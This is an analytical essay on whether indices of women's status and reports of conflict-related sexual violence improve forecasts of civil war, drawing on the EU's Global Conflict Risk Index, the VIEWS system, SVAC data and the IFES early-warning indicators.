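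It is still unclear whether seats for women help peace last. Settlements that both sides intend to keep are more likely to include women and to hold elections women can win, and they would probably have lasted anyway. Seats for women could therefore be a sign of a sound peace rather than a cause of it. That would weaken the case for quotas as a way to prevent war, but monitors could still use the seats to identify fragile settlements, provided women fill them early enough to add information beyond the terms of the agreement.

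## What happened when women's status was added to forecasting models

Dahlum and Wig tested the Women's Political Empowerment Index on randomly held-back data, in a model they had built to explain civil war. The most direct test in a working forecasting system was in 2022, when European Commission researchers added the same index to a model that already had 21 other variables. The index did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the researchers kept it for other reasons.

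### The Global Conflict Risk Index

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, built the Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI) in 2014. The index supplies the numbers for the European Union's conflict early warning system, and country specialists then add their own assessments. *The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2022) describes a thorough revision of the model, which added a measure of women's status.

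The GCRI estimates the risk of violent conflict inside each of 138 countries over the next four years, excluding wars between states. It predicts incidence and counts conflicts of any of UCDP's three types that kill more than 25 people in a year.

The GCRI estimates the probability of conflict with a logistic regression, the same kind of model that Caprioli used. The regression multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A separate model estimates the number of deaths. Schvitz and colleagues trained both models on data for about 175 countries since 1991, using 22 variables.

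| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Political | Democracy, state capacity, repression, corruption |
| Security | Recent internal conflict, years since last conflict, conflict in neighbouring countries, homicide rate |
| Social | Female empowerment, ethnic exclusion, ethnic ties across borders |
| Economy | GDP per person, income inequality, trade openness, oil exports, food security, unemployment |
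| Geography and environment | Droughts, temperature change |
| Demographics | Population, share of young people, child mortality |

The four political variables and the women's index, here called "female empowerment", come from V-Dem. The team chose V-Dem partly because it has few gaps. The old version of the GCRI was missing 19 percent of its values on average, and the revised version is missing 5 percent. Poor data are therefore less likely to explain a weak result here than they would be for most measures of women's lives.

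### How the Commission chose its variables

Policymakers tend to distrust a model that seems too simple or leaves out a risk they know about. But every extra variable makes it easier for a model to fit accidents in the old data, which then hurts its forecasts. Schvitz and colleagues tried to balance the two with five criteria:

- There should be a clear theoretical argument that the variable is related to conflict.
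- Research should show that the variable influences conflict risk or at least indicates it.
- Data should be open, regularly updated and available for all 176 countries since the end of the Cold War.
- The variable should not overlap heavily with others in the model.
- Adding the variable should reduce prediction errors, or at least not increase them.

The last criterion is easy to meet, since a variable with no effect on the forecasts would pass. The team also applied the other criteria with some flexibility. It kept trade openness, income inequality, unemployment and a large youth population, despite finding no strong evidence that any of them causes or predicts internal conflict. It removed only three variables. One was missing for more than 80 percent of the cases, another had no data after 2011, and the third nearly duplicated the measure of democracy. So the fact that the EU's model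 contains a measure of women's status isn't evidence that the measure predicts conflict.

#### Variables alone and in combination

Schvitz and colleagues built a separate model for each variable to see how well it predicted conflict by itself. They trained each model on eight consecutive years, used it to predict the following year, and repeated this ten times with different periods. They ranked the variables by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

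Measures of past and current conflict ranked highest by a wide margin. Population, trade openness, corruption, child mortality, GDP per person, ethnic exclusion and food security followed. Unemployment, homicide, income inequality, droughts and temperature change ranked lowest.

A variable that predicts well alone may not improve a model that already includes other variables, so the team also used an algorithm to build a model. The algorithm started with no variables and kept adding the most useful one remaining until the fit to data from 1991 to 2016 stopped improving. It selected 11 of the 21 variables then in the existing model. Its choices differ from the ranking in ways that matter for any indicator proposed because of a correlation.

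| Variable | Alone | In the 11-variable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent internal conflict | Among the strongest | Yes |
| Population | Strong | Yes |
| Trade openness | Strong | No |
| Child mortality | Strong | No |
| GDP per person | Strong | No |
| Income inequality | Weak | Yes |
| Unemployment | Weak | Yes |

GDP per person is one of the best-known correlates of civil war, but the algorithm left it out. Conflict history, state capacity, corruption and the other variables already in the model presumably carried most of the same information. Income inequality has little predictive power by itself, but it improved the forecasts once the model had accounted for other variables.

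The 11-variable model did about as well as the full 21-variable model. Its AUPRC was 0.8840, against 0.8844 for the full model, and the other accuracy measures were just as close. Schvitz and colleagues concluded that the ten extra variables did not harm the forecasts and kept them.

These scores may come from the training data by mistake. The team describes them as results for 2017 to 2020, which the models had not seen. But elsewhere in the same document, the full model scores 0.921 on 2017 to 2020 and 0.884 on its training years, and all four of its scores in the comparison with the 11-variable model match the training scores once rounded. If the team did score both models on the training data, the near tie isn't an out-of-sample result. It is also less surprising, since the algorithm stopped adding variables when they no longer improved the fit to that data.

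The comparison between the two models is still more reliable than either score, because both models used the same data. Extra variables almost always improve a model's fit to the data it was trained on. If ten extra variables barely improve that fit, they probably won't do much to improve forecasts for later years.

### What the women's index added

Schvitz and colleagues scored each of 22 variables alone, and the Women's Political Empowerment Index ranked around the middle. The index correlated fairly strongly with democracy and with repression. Adding it to the other 21 variables had "no discernible impact on predictive performance".

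The team does not report the model's scores with and without the index, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasts got very slightly better or worse, or how much the difference would vary between test periods. But a large gain would have been obvious, and the team had every reason to report one.

The team kept the index on theoretical grounds. It cited Caprioli's 2005 study and other research linking women's status to peace, and thought the index complemented the two ethnic variables in the social group. It also suggested that even if gender inequality doesn't cause war, the index is a useful indicator of inequality and repression more generally. That is a reasonable argument for showing the index to a diplomat who wants to understand a country, but a weak one for using it to forecast, because the model already includes repression.

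The GCRI has changed little since then. The Joint Research Centre's web page *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* describes a model with 22 structural variables, a four-year horizon and the same combined target, now for 140 countries. The centre does not appear to have published a later test of the women's index.

### Why the forecasts did not improve

#### Overlap with democracy and repression

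The women's index and the GCRI's political variables partly measure the same things. The index includes women's civil liberties, and the GCRI's democracy variable covers civil liberties, the rule of law and elections. The GCRI's repression variable measures freedom from political killings, and governments that jail or kill their opponents rarely protect women's right to organise.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. Suppose the other variables together can predict a share R² of the variation in the women's index. Then

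VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1 means that a variable does not overlap with the others. Schvitz and colleagues treated values above 5 as a possible concern and values above 10 as a problem. At a VIF of 5, the other variables predict 80 percent of a variable's variation, and the margin of error for its estimated weight is about 2.2 times (the square root of 5) as wide as it would be without overlap. The highest values in the GCRI were slightly above 5 before the team added the women's index, and adding it increased the overlap a little.

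The order in which variables join a model affects how useful they look, and the team added the women's index last, after democracy and repression. If the team had started with the women's index and added democracy last, democracy might have seemed useless too. The test therefore shows that a forecaster who already has V-Dem's general ratings gains little from also having its ratings for women, but it can't show that democracy matters and women's status does not.

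Past wars probably account for more of the overlap. If low female status raises the risk of war, a country where women's status has been low for decades has probably already had a war. The number of years since its last conflict then captures much of the effect of women's status.

#### Slow change

Schvitz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the GCRI's variables are structural. The women's index has a further disadvantage in four-year forecasts, which require future values for the model's variables. The team projected 12 variables, including GDP and food security, by extending recent trends, but assumed that the other ten, including the women's index, democracy and repression, would stay at their latest values.

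If a government banned women from public office in the second year of a forecast, the model would keep using the old score until an update included the new one. Gaps like this affect forecast performance. Using the projections for the 12 variables, instead of freezing everything at its 2016 level, raised the AUPRC for 2017 to 2020 from 0.900 to 0.924, a much bigger gain than the ten extra variables produced in the earlier comparison.

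Indicators that change from week to week might avoid the problem, as supporters of local warning systems argue. None of the GCRI's 22 variables changes that often.

#### A target full of continuing wars

The GCRI forecasts incidence, so most of the conflicts it has to predict are already under way. According to the VIEWS team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), the previous month's death toll is such a strong predictor that the team includes it in every model.

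An invented example shows how this can hide a useful indicator. Suppose that 50 of 140 countries had a conflict last year, that 45 of those conflicts continue this year, and that new conflicts start in four of the 90 countries that were at peace. A forecast that copies last year's list would predict 50 conflicts, of which 45 would occur, so its precision would be 90 percent. It would correctly predict 45 of this year's 49 conflicts, so its recall would be 92 percent.

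Suppose that women's status strongly predicts where new conflicts start. Of the 90 peaceful countries, the 45 where women's status is lowest have three of the four new conflicts. Their risk is 6.7 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the other 45. But the risk in the 50 countries with recent conflicts is 90 percent, so a model would still rank every peaceful country below them. Adding the indicator would raise the AUPRC for incidence by less than 0.01.

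An official who watches only the 90 peaceful countries, however, could use the indicator to cut the watch list in half and still catch three of the four outbreaks.

A real index of women's status could work this way, and the GCRI's test would probably not have detected it. The test would have produced the same result if the index did not help forecast new conflicts.

### Can a poor predictor still be a cause?

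*Predicting Civil Conflict with Machine Learning*, an article on the website Vision of Humanity, describes a project that tested how well 58 variables from the literature predicted civil conflict five years ahead. The researchers measured each variable's importance by how much the error rose when they removed it. An existing conflict was the best predictor, even that far ahead, and importance dropped after the first seven variables. The article argues that the causes of war should predict it, so economists looking for those causes should drop variables that don't.

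If that argument is right, the GCRI result counts against the view that empowering women prevents war. But the argument can fail when one variable works through another. Suppose that women's political power leads governments to use less repression, which in turn leads to fewer wars. A model that includes repression would then lose no accuracy without women's power, even though women's power helped prevent the wars. Two variables that carry the same information can also both look unimportant, because the model loses little accuracy when either is removed, though it would lose more without both. A fairer test would remove the women's index along with democracy and repression, then measure how much of the lost accuracy returns when only the index is added back.

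For a forecaster this is mostly academic. If repression already captures the effect of women's power, the forecast doesn't need both.

It is less likely that the result came from a threshold effect the logistic regression missed. Logistic regression gives each variable a fixed weight, so it would miss a pattern in which, say, women's status matters only in poor countries. A random forest can find such patterns, but when Schvitz and colleagues tried one with the same 22 variables, it did no better than the logistic regression for 2017 to 2020.

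### Structural variables in other forecasting studies

The women's index isn't the only structural variable that has helped forecasts less than hoped. In two studies of conflict in Africa, the usefulness of such variables depended heavily on the forecasting question, although neither study looked at women's status separately.

#### Hundreds of variables for each country

In *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022) forecast changes in battle deaths in African countries two to seven months ahead. They built a separate model for each country. Each model could draw on 653 variables from the VIEWS team, including 363 World Bank development indicators and 129 V-Dem ratings, plus 100 series that they made from GDELT, a database of events reported in the world's news.

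A normal regression cannot handle more variables than months of data. The study used an elastic net, which adds a penalty for every weight that is not zero, so a variable stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Cross-validation determines the size of the penalty.

The variables that the method kept varied widely between countries. In Nigeria, 43 of the 48 were World Bank or V-Dem indicators. In Rwanda, one variable at a time was enough. In 11 of the 26 countries where the method could choose variables, it relied mainly on structural variables and non-violent events, with no measure of past violence. In the other 15, past conflict or violent events were among the main predictors.

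These results seem to favour structural indicators, but they should be treated with caution. Because each country has its own model, a slow-moving variable can help only if its trend matches the trend in deaths, not by distinguishing dangerous countries from safe ones. Among hundreds of such variables, some will match by chance. In Senegal, the method kept maternal mortality along with stunting and malnutrition. Some international indices count maternal mortality as a measure of gender inequality, while Attinà and colleagues describe it as a poverty indicator. Its selection for the Senegal model doesn't show which of the two it was measuring.

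Attinà and colleagues tested removing only one source, the news events. They did not remove the V-Dem ratings or any indicators about women. Without the news events, forecasts improved slightly for most countries and worsened only for Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Niger. Attinà and colleagues still wanted to keep the events because they made the forecasts easier to interpret, much as the Commission kept the women's index for its theoretical value.

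#### Does background predict how big a conflict will be?

Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, asked whether a conflict's setting predicts how large it will become. They grouped ACLED's records for Africa into 5,659 chains of related violence and collected 22 background measures for each, including income, roads, population, rainfall and ethnic groups. A clustering algorithm sorted the chains into three types: major unrest in crowded areas with good infrastructure, local conflicts, and small sporadic or spillover events.

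The types made intuitive sense. For example, the Boko Haram and Al-Shabaab insurgencies both fell under major unrest. But knowing a conflict's type removed less than 0.1 bits of the roughly 1.3 bits of uncertainty about its size, whether Kushwaha and colleagues measured size by deaths, duration or area. Forecasts from a random forest generally got worse when they trained it on each type separately, which is what "hurt" in the title refers to.

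The result is narrower than the title suggests. Every case in the data was already a conflict, so the study can't show whether background conditions help predict where conflict will start. None of the 22 measures concerns women's status directly, though one, the birth rate, is close to Caprioli's measure of inequality. If a high birth rate indicates a higher risk of war, this study gives no reason to think it also indicates a larger war.

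### Gender variables inside VIEWS

VIEWS already uses some information on women. *Forecasting armed conflict in the Sahel* (Hegre, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) lists gender equality among the World Bank data in the system's development model, alongside debt, education, unemployment, health care, malnutrition and migration. A separate model of political institutions uses V-Dem's ratings of democracy, civil and political rights, freedom of movement and the rule of law.

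The VIEWS team tests its models by removing them one at a time. This cannot isolate the effect of gender because the development model also includes poverty, health and population, any of which could explain why it performs well in 36-month forecasts. To measure what the gender variables contribute, the team would have to remove only those and run the whole system again, and it does not appear to have published such a test. No one seems to have tried adding the Women's Political Empowerment Index to VIEWS either.

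Hegre and colleagues report that in the VIEWS forecasts, risk falls only a little as the rule of law improves from a very low level, but falls a lot as it improves from moderate to fairly high. If risk follows the same pattern as women's empowerment improves, a measure of empowerment would do little to distinguish the most repressive countries from each other, and more to identify the countries in the middle that are unlikely to have a war.

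### The missing test for new conflicts

The GCRI did not test onset, where a structural index such as this one has the best chance of being useful. Over short periods, the index would have to improve on forecasts based on news and events. According to *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025), models that follow news topics show promise for predicting outbreaks, though they mostly work at the level of whole countries. *Forecasting Civil Wars* finds that, over short windows, a model based on the process of political confrontation forecasts onset better than models based on countries' structural characteristics. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* cites earlier work in which news text helped predict outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. A yearly rating of women's political power is unlikely to add much to such signals. Over several years,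 the index would have to improve on income, population, democracy and the time since the last war, which also change slowly and often leave many countries with similar scores.

No published study seems to have tested whether adding women's status improves forecasts of onset in later years. Bussmann studied onset, as did Dahlum and Wig, but neither study scored forecasts of later years. The GCRI researchers aimed to forecast later years, but they scored incidence rather than onset. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems' *Literature Review of Gender-Sensitive Indicators for Early Warning of Violence and Conflict* (2021), which covered more than 60 documents, found that early warning systems used gender-sensitive indicators rarely and inconsistently, and that studies of how well the indicators work were not public. Some governments or agencies may therefore have tested them privately.

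The test would not be expensive. V-Dem's data are free, and UCDP's records of conflicts involving governments go back to 1946. A researcher could take only the countries at peace in each year and fit a model with the usual predictors on data up to, for example, 1990. The researcher could then score the model's forecasts for later years, add the women's index, and score the same years again. The difference would show how much, if at all, the index improves forecasts of conflict onset.

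In VIEWS, a conflict onset is the first month with at least 25 battle deaths after two years in which no month reached that level. Under this rule, a country that loses 20 people to fighting every month counts as having no conflict until the monthly toll reaches 25, so some "new" conflicts are escalations of old ones. A forecaster testing whether low female status predicts conflict in peaceful countries should exclude these escalations.

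The main obstacle is the small number of onsets. In the decade that Ward and colleagues used, the model predicted 15 of 40 onsets at the more lenient cut-off. If adding an index of women's status helped it predict three more, recall would rise from 38 to 45 percent, but chance could easily produce a gain of that size. Repeating the test over several decades would help, as would looking only at countries that have recently stopped fighting, where new violence is much more common.

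## Sexual violence by armed groups as a warning of renewed fighting

Conflict-related sexual violence is rape and other sexual violence by armed actors that is linked to a conflict. The Georgetown Institute's Just Security article argues that a rise in such violence while a conflict is inactive can predict a return to combat. An armed group's conduct can change within weeks, unlike national indices of women's status, so this indicator might help forecast when a war will occur as well as where.

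The main evidence comes from a 2021 article by Robert Nagel in International Studies Quarterly. Nagel examined all inactive years of conflicts within states from 1989 to 2015. His data on sexual violence came from the Sexual Violence in Armed Conflict dataset (SVAC), which covers armies, rebel groups and pro-government militias. Conflicts were more likely to re-escalate when rebels were reported to have committed sexual violence in both the active and inactive periods.

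SVAC follows UCDP in classing a conflict as inactive when it causes fewer than 25 battle deaths a year. A conflict in which rebels still hold territory and kill 20 soldiers a year is therefore inactive, and a few more ambushes would count as a return to war.

Nagel's result concerns armed groups whose reported sexual violence continued after the battles subsided. Such a group's behavior may not change from one year to the next. The result suggests that some quiet conflicts are more likely to restart than others. The Just Security article makes a stronger claim, that an increase in sexual violence warns of renewed fighting.

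### From forced recruitment to renewed war

The explanation starts with how armed groups recruit. *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (Nordås and Cohen, 2021) reviews the research, including Cohen's comparison of civil wars and her fieldwork in three postwar countries. Her central finding is that groups that recruit by force are more likely to commit rape. Abducted men have little reason to trust the others in their unit, and Cohen argues that gang rape, the most commonly reported form of wartime rape, creates bonds between them. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front relied on forced recruits and committed far more rape than the other groups in the war, although it taught its fighters that rape was a serious offence. Cohen and Nordås later found the same pattern among pro-government militias.

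Nagel extends this argument to lulls in fighting. If rape helps bind fighters together, a group that commits it during a lull probably still has units to hold together and may be adding to them. A group that keeps or gathers men at such a time is more likely to be preparing to fight again than one that is sending them home.

A forecaster has to infer forced recruitment from rape, and that inference can be unreliable even if forced recruitment makes rape more likely. Suppose that 30 of 100 armed groups recruit by force, and that 18 of those 30 commit rape, compared with 21 of the other 70. Forced recruitment then doubles the risk of rape, from 30 to 60 percent. But of the 39 groups that commit rape, only 18, or 46 percent, recruit by force. An observer who concluded from rapes by one of these groups that it recruited by force would be wrong more often than not.

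Other explanations of wartime rape change what the same reports imply about future fighting. If fighters rape because nobody stops them, reports during a lull may only show that discipline is poor. If commanders use rape to drive people out of contested land, a rise could come shortly before an offensive, and the indicator would work for a reason unrelated to recruitment. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood describes a third possibility, in which rape spreads among fighters as a practice that commanders tolerate but do not order. Cohen and Wood (2025) add in *Wartime sexual violence* that some armed groups use sexual violence as a policy for managing their own fighters' sexual and reproductive lives. In Uganda, the Lord's Resistance Army organised forced marriage within its ranks and severely punished sexual violence outside those marriages. Although such a settled practice or policy reveals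 a lot about the group, it does little to help predict whether the group will fight next year.

The indicator is also no help in forecasting renewed fighting by groups that forbid rape. Nordås and Cohen name the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the FMLN in El Salvador and Shining Path in Peru as groups that largely suppressed rape while committing other kinds of violence. The Tamil Tigers signed a ceasefire in 2002 and had returned to full-scale war by 2006. A monitor who relied on reports of rape by the rebels would probably have seen no warning.

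Who commits the violence also matters. SVAC contains more reports against governments than against rebels. The share of state forces with a report peaked at about 60 percent, in 2002 and 2012, and the share of rebel groups peaked at 40 percent, in 2002. Yet Nordås and Cohen cite a study by Chu and Braithwaite in which more sexual violence by state forces went with a greater chance of a negotiated outcome. They read this violence as a sign of weakness that makes a government readier to settle. Another study in the review suggests that leaders tolerate more sexual violence when their group's survival is in doubt. The same kind of report could therefore come from a group that is rebuilding, a group that is collapsing, or a government that is about to negotiate. A warning system that combined all these reports would lose much of whatever signal they contain.

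### Groups that split

Nagel and Doctor (2020), in *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence and Rebel Group Fragmentation*, studied 105 rebel organisations active between 1989 and 2014 and found that sexual violence made an organisation six times as likely to split. This is the opposite of what might be expected if rape binds fighters together.

Nagel and Doctor argue that rape builds loyalty among the men in a battalion who commit it together, which makes the wider organisation easier to break apart. A lieutenant thinking of leaving needs to be confident that his men will follow him, and their loyalty to one another gives him that confidence. Nagel and Doctor's first example is Darfur, where the Sudan Liberation Movement/Army split in October 2005 and a faction under Minni Minawi emerged. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department had reported rapes by the movement in the previous two years.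 In Liberia, the rebel group ULIMO, which had also committed sexual violence, split in two.

Splits in armed groups matter to forecasters because other research links them to the intensity and length of wars and to how well peace holds. A faction that rejects a ceasefire can restart a war that its former leaders meant to end. This is a second way sexual violence can lead to renewed fighting, even if the group isn't recruiting.

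A factor of six is large for conflict research, but its usefulness depends on the base rate. If 1 percent of groups without reported sexual violence split in a given year, 6 percent of groups with it would, and predicting a split for each of them would be wrong 94 percent of the time. If that 1 percent were 5 percent instead, the predictions would be right 30 percent of the time, which would be worth a mediator's attention. The ratio might also be smaller for later organisations than for those in the sample.

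### How the dataset scores a year

These findings are only as reliable as the reports behind them. SVAC defines sexual violence as seven acts: rape, sexual slavery, forced prostitution, forced pregnancy, forced sterilisation or abortion, sexual mutilation and sexual torture. It leaves out violence by civilians, including husbands. For each armed actor in each conflict and year, coders read the annual and special reports of the US State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and score each source separately from 0 to 3. López (2023) sets out the coding rules in *Explaining Discrepancies in Measures of Wartime Sexual Violence*.

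| Score | Typical wording in the source | Number of reports, if the wording doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 3, massive | "systematic", "massive", "tool of war" | 1,000 or more |
| 2, numerous | "widespread", "common", "persistent" | 25 to 999 |
| 1, isolated | "reports", "isolated reports" | Fewer than 25 |
| 0, none | No sexual violence that the coder can link to the actor, conflict and year | None |

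The score depends mostly on the adjectives in the sources. If an official writes "systematic" where a colleague would have written "widespread", the group's score rises from 2 to 3. When coders use numbers instead, a rise from 30 reports to 900 leaves the score at 2. The scale can separate groups with a terrible record from groups with none, but it will miss many of the increases that the Just Security article treats as the warning. The codebook includes a bold, underlined instruction not to estimate numbers of victims from the data.

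About 80 percent of the 10,954 observations from 1989 to 2015 are zeros. A zero can mean that a report did not mention sexual violence, or that it was too vague to code, for instance because it blamed "some rebel groups" without naming one. López found 58 observations in which one source supported a score of 3 and another a 0, and 98 more in which the scores were 2 and 0. She expected most of the zeros in the 58 cases to come from vague reports, particularly about rebels, but had not yet checked them. If she is right, the errors are concentrated among rebels, the subject of Nagel's argument. Splits within rebel groups would make this worse, since witnesses may not know which faction attacked them.

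Krüger and Nordås (2020), in *A latent variable approach to measuring wartime sexual violence*, address the disagreements by combining the three scores in a latent variable model, as Karim and Hill do for women's status. They also link each year's estimate to those of the years around it. This model performed better than the raw scores and a version that ignored time, but it can't detect violence that all three organisations missed.

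### Silence and attention

Many survivors never report what happened to them, out of shame or fear of reprisal. In Sri Lanka, researchers used a list experiment, which lets people disclose an experience without naming it. Each person sees a list of experiences and gives only the number that apply. Half of the people get a list that includes sexual violence, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of how common it is. Nordås and Cohen recount that this estimate was ten times higher than the one from direct questions, and that the experiment revealed male survivors whom earlier work had missed.

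Under-reporting of sexual violence harms a forecast mainly when the share of cases recorded differs between places or changes over time, because a warning system would treat differences in reporting as differences in violence. If a tenth of cases were recorded in every conflict, the ranking of conflicts would not change. When fighting subsides, roads and clinics reopen, so more survivors may come forward just as the violence falls. Foreign reporters may also leave, and reports may stop while the violence continues. Reports can also be inflated where people need survivor status to get aid or where advocates stress sexual violence to draw attention to a crisis.

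Reporting bias could explain part of Nagel's result. López cites research by Davenport and Ball showing that human rights organisations are more likely to report on abuses that involve many killings. If that holds in inactive years, the inactive conflicts with reports of rape will tend to be those where people are still dying, but in numbers below the threshold of 25. Those conflicts are the most likely to cross it again. Reports of rape would then predict renewed war partly because they are a proxy for these deaths, which forecasters can get directly from UCDP data.

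International attention could also distort the data. Nordås and Cohen describe an earlier study by Nagel, which found that mediation is more likely where rebels' sexual violence is public knowledge. Reports of sexual violence are also associated with stronger action by the UN Security Council. If this attention prevents some wars from restarting, past data will understate how dangerous those conflicts would have been without it.

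### Slow data and faster sources

Data on sexual violence by armed groups cannot warn of renewed fighting if they come out years late, however accurate they are. When Cohen and Nordås introduced the *Sexual Violence in Armed Conflict* (SVAC) dataset in 2014, its data ended in 2009. PRIO's own release, last updated in November 2016, also stops at 2009. The version López used ends in 2015, with a codebook updated in February 2021. A companion dataset on the forms of sexual violence, by Dumaine, Nordås and colleagues (2022), also ends in 2015. Researchers can use such data to explain past wars, but a forecaster in early 2016 had no SVAC scores for 2015, the year that would have mattered most. Coding reports on the day they come out would shorten the delay but not remove it.

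Event data are quicker. ACLED's weekly data have had a separate category for sexual violence since March 2019. ACLED gives each event only one type, so a rape during mob violence is recorded as mob violence with a tag for sexual violence, and a count of the main category alone will miss it. The category also covers far fewer years than SVAC, which limits how many restarted wars a model could learn from.

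News reports may be even quicker. *Using Data Science to Examine Conflict-Related Sexual Violence*, a 2025 study in the journal Violence Against Women, notes that the media are often the first to report such violence and turns to data science to help with the shortage of data. Software can process thousands of articles a day in many languages, but *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* notes that automated systems do less to corroborate and validate the events they find. Coverage also varies with how open a country's government is.

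Sexual violence is harder to identify in text than killing. Nordås and Cohen point out that witnesses and reporters use euphemisms and indirect descriptions, which software that looks for explicit terms will miss. Kishi (2025), in *Counting and documenting conflict-related sexual violence*, warns that automated systems produce false cases as well as omitting real ones. In a quiet conflict, false positives could be the bigger problem because there are few real events to find, and an article about a trial for rapes committed ten years ago contains the words the software looks for.

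Faster counts of sexual violence can also arrive too late to be a warning. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, the number of rape cases treated at 42 health facilities rose fivefold in the week from 27 January to 2 February 2025, according to UNICEF figures in *Investigators are increasingly using technology in conflict-related sexual assault cases*. These figures arrived far sooner than any annual report, but M23 rebels took the city of Goma that same week. The figures therefore gave no advance warning of the offensive, though they could still have told aid agencies where to send medical staff.

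### What a proper test would look like

Nobody appears to have published an out-of-sample test of Nagel's re-escalation finding or of the result on splits. Nordås and Cohen's review describes associations throughout, and says better data might make it possible to predict sexual violence, rather than renewed fighting. Early-warning work has often had the same aim. The indicators from UN Action (2022), a United Nations network on sexual violence in conflict, are meant to warn of sexual violence. They draw on past conflicts where it was widespread or systematic, so those cases can't show how often the same signs appeared without mass rape following.

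For this test, a researcher would list every conflict that was inactive in each year and record whether it caused at least 25 battle deaths in the next. The baseline model would use only how many people the last round of fighting killed, how long ago it ended, and how many people died in the inactive year itself. The researcher would fit it on data up to, say, 2004 and forecast 2005, then add 2005 to the training data and forecast 2006, and so on to the last year of data. The researcher would then repeat the process with reports of rebel sexual violence added to the model and compare the two sets of forecasts by AUPRC.

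A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 100 conflicts are inactive and 15 restart the following year. The deaths-only model flags 20 of the 100. Rape by rebels is reported in 20 conflicts, 12 of which the model has already flagged.

| Alarm raised by | Alarms | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past deaths | 20 | 8 | 40% | 53% |
| Reports of rape | 20 | 6 | 30% | 40% |
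| Either | 28 | 9 | 32% | 60% |

On their own, reports of sexual violence look valuable because they are right 30 percent of the time, twice the base rate. Adding them to a model based on past deaths catches one more war but also raises seven more false alarms. A deaths-only model with a cut-off low enough to raise the same 28 alarms might have caught that war too. The gain would have been much larger if the reports had been equally precise but had flagged mostly different conflicts from the deaths model. Only comparing forecasts with and without the reports can show which case is closer to the truth.

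Information that was unavailable at the forecast date could bias the test in three ways. SVAC covers the interim years between two periods of fighting and the five years after a conflict, but a year can be labelled "interim" only once fighting has resumed, so a model that used the label would be using the outcome it is meant to forecast. The latent variable estimates have a similar flaw, because a model that links neighbouring years lets reports from 2006 influence the estimate for 2005. The researcher would need to re-estimate them for each forecast from earlier reports alone. The model should also use only what had been published by the forecast date, which would rule out relying on SVAC's releases and mean going back to the original reports.

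Researchers could also test forced recruitment directly. If rape matters as a sign that a group is gathering men, reports of abductions should predict renewed war at least as well as reports of rape do. Nordås (2026), in *Perpetrators of conflict-related sexual violence*, recommends child recruitment and weak oversight as early warnings of sexual violence, so monitors already have a reason to collect this information. Adding reports of rape to a model that already includes past deaths and abductions would be a stricter test, and would show whether they improve forecasts beyond the recruitment they are supposed to indicate.

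## Local warning systems that track changes in daily life

An index of women's status did not noticeably improve the European Commission's forecasts, but supporters of gender-based indicators can argue that the Commission tested the wrong kind of data. A sudden fall in the number of women at a market might show that violence is a week away, which a yearly rating of women's political power cannot do.

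In *Gender-Sensitive Indicators for Early Warning of Violence and Conflict*, written for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), Allen and Chirillo (2021) argue that warning systems rely too much on structural indicators such as literacy or women's seats in parliament. The number of seats women hold may change only at an election every three to five years. Allen and Chirillo accept that structural indicators might help with long-range forecasts. For warnings days or weeks ahead, they propose dynamic indicators that local observers can record almost as events happen. IFES developed the framework with the US State Department.

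Famine forecasting offers a precedent. According to IFES's literature review, forecasters in the late 1980s and early 1990s tracked the weight of baby girls. Families in many cultures feed boys first, so a fall in girls' weight could be an early sign of a food crisis.

The equivalent hope for political violence is that women notice danger before it appears in any dataset. The same review cites studies in Kosovo and Sierra Leone, where women had seen people stockpiling weapons and knew of imminent attacks but had no way to report them. If women stay away from a market because of such knowledge, their absence gives a forecaster new information, but it adds nothing to a record of clashes if they are reacting to a clash that everyone has heard about.

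### Earlier proposals

Schmeidl and Piza-Lopez (2002) set out the first broad framework for gender-based early warning in *Gender and Conflict Early Warning*, written for the peacebuilding charity International Alert and the Swiss institute Swisspeace. They suggested 50 indicators, including jewellery sales, hoarding, and propaganda that celebrates militarised masculinity, and called for empirical tests of their assumptions.

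Several organisations built gender-based indicators into warning systems. In 2006 the United Nations Development Fund for Women tried 46 indicators in the Solomon Islands. CEWARN, a warning network in the Horn of Africa, tracked bride prices, which change with the supply of livestock and the frequency of cattle raids. IFES found no published study of whether either effort improved warnings.

Saferworld, another peacebuilding charity, was more sceptical in its 2014 briefing *Gender and Conflict Early Warning*. It found little evidence that measures of women's empowerment help anticipate outbreaks of war, and doubted that any one set of gender-sensitive indicators would work everywhere. In parts of South Sudan and northern Uganda, for example, men raid cattle to pay for marriages, so a high bride price may signal danger there but have nothing to do with conflict elsewhere.

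Saferworld also noticed that earlier lists rarely specified whether an indicator was meant to show the risk of conflict or its effects on women. Its compilation of those lists includes sexual abuse by security forces and conflict-related deaths. Both can rise because fighting has already begun, in which case they give no warning of it.

### How IFES chose its indicators

IFES started with an inventory of more than 300 indicators that earlier projects had used or suggested. Hardly any had a record of testing or a supporting dataset. Its researchers discarded the structural indicators, drafted a short list of dynamic ones, and interviewed 24 specialists about it. After a trial in Nigeria, they revised the list at two workshops. The final version has 14 indicators in five categories.

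| Category | Indicators | Tried in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Security and justice | Women's share of people in common places; male gatherings and non-local men; violent arrests; reported gender-based violence; threats and attacks on women in public roles | Common places, arrests, gender-based violence |
| Social norms and gender equality | Sexist or homophobic propaganda; changes in how women and girls dress | Propaganda |
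| Politics and governance | Electoral violence; restrictions on NGOs, especially women's organisations | Electoral violence |
| Economy | Women's rapid attempts to get cash, such as selling jewellery; unemployment by gender and age | None |
| Other | Households headed by women; demand for contraception; trafficking of women and girls | None |

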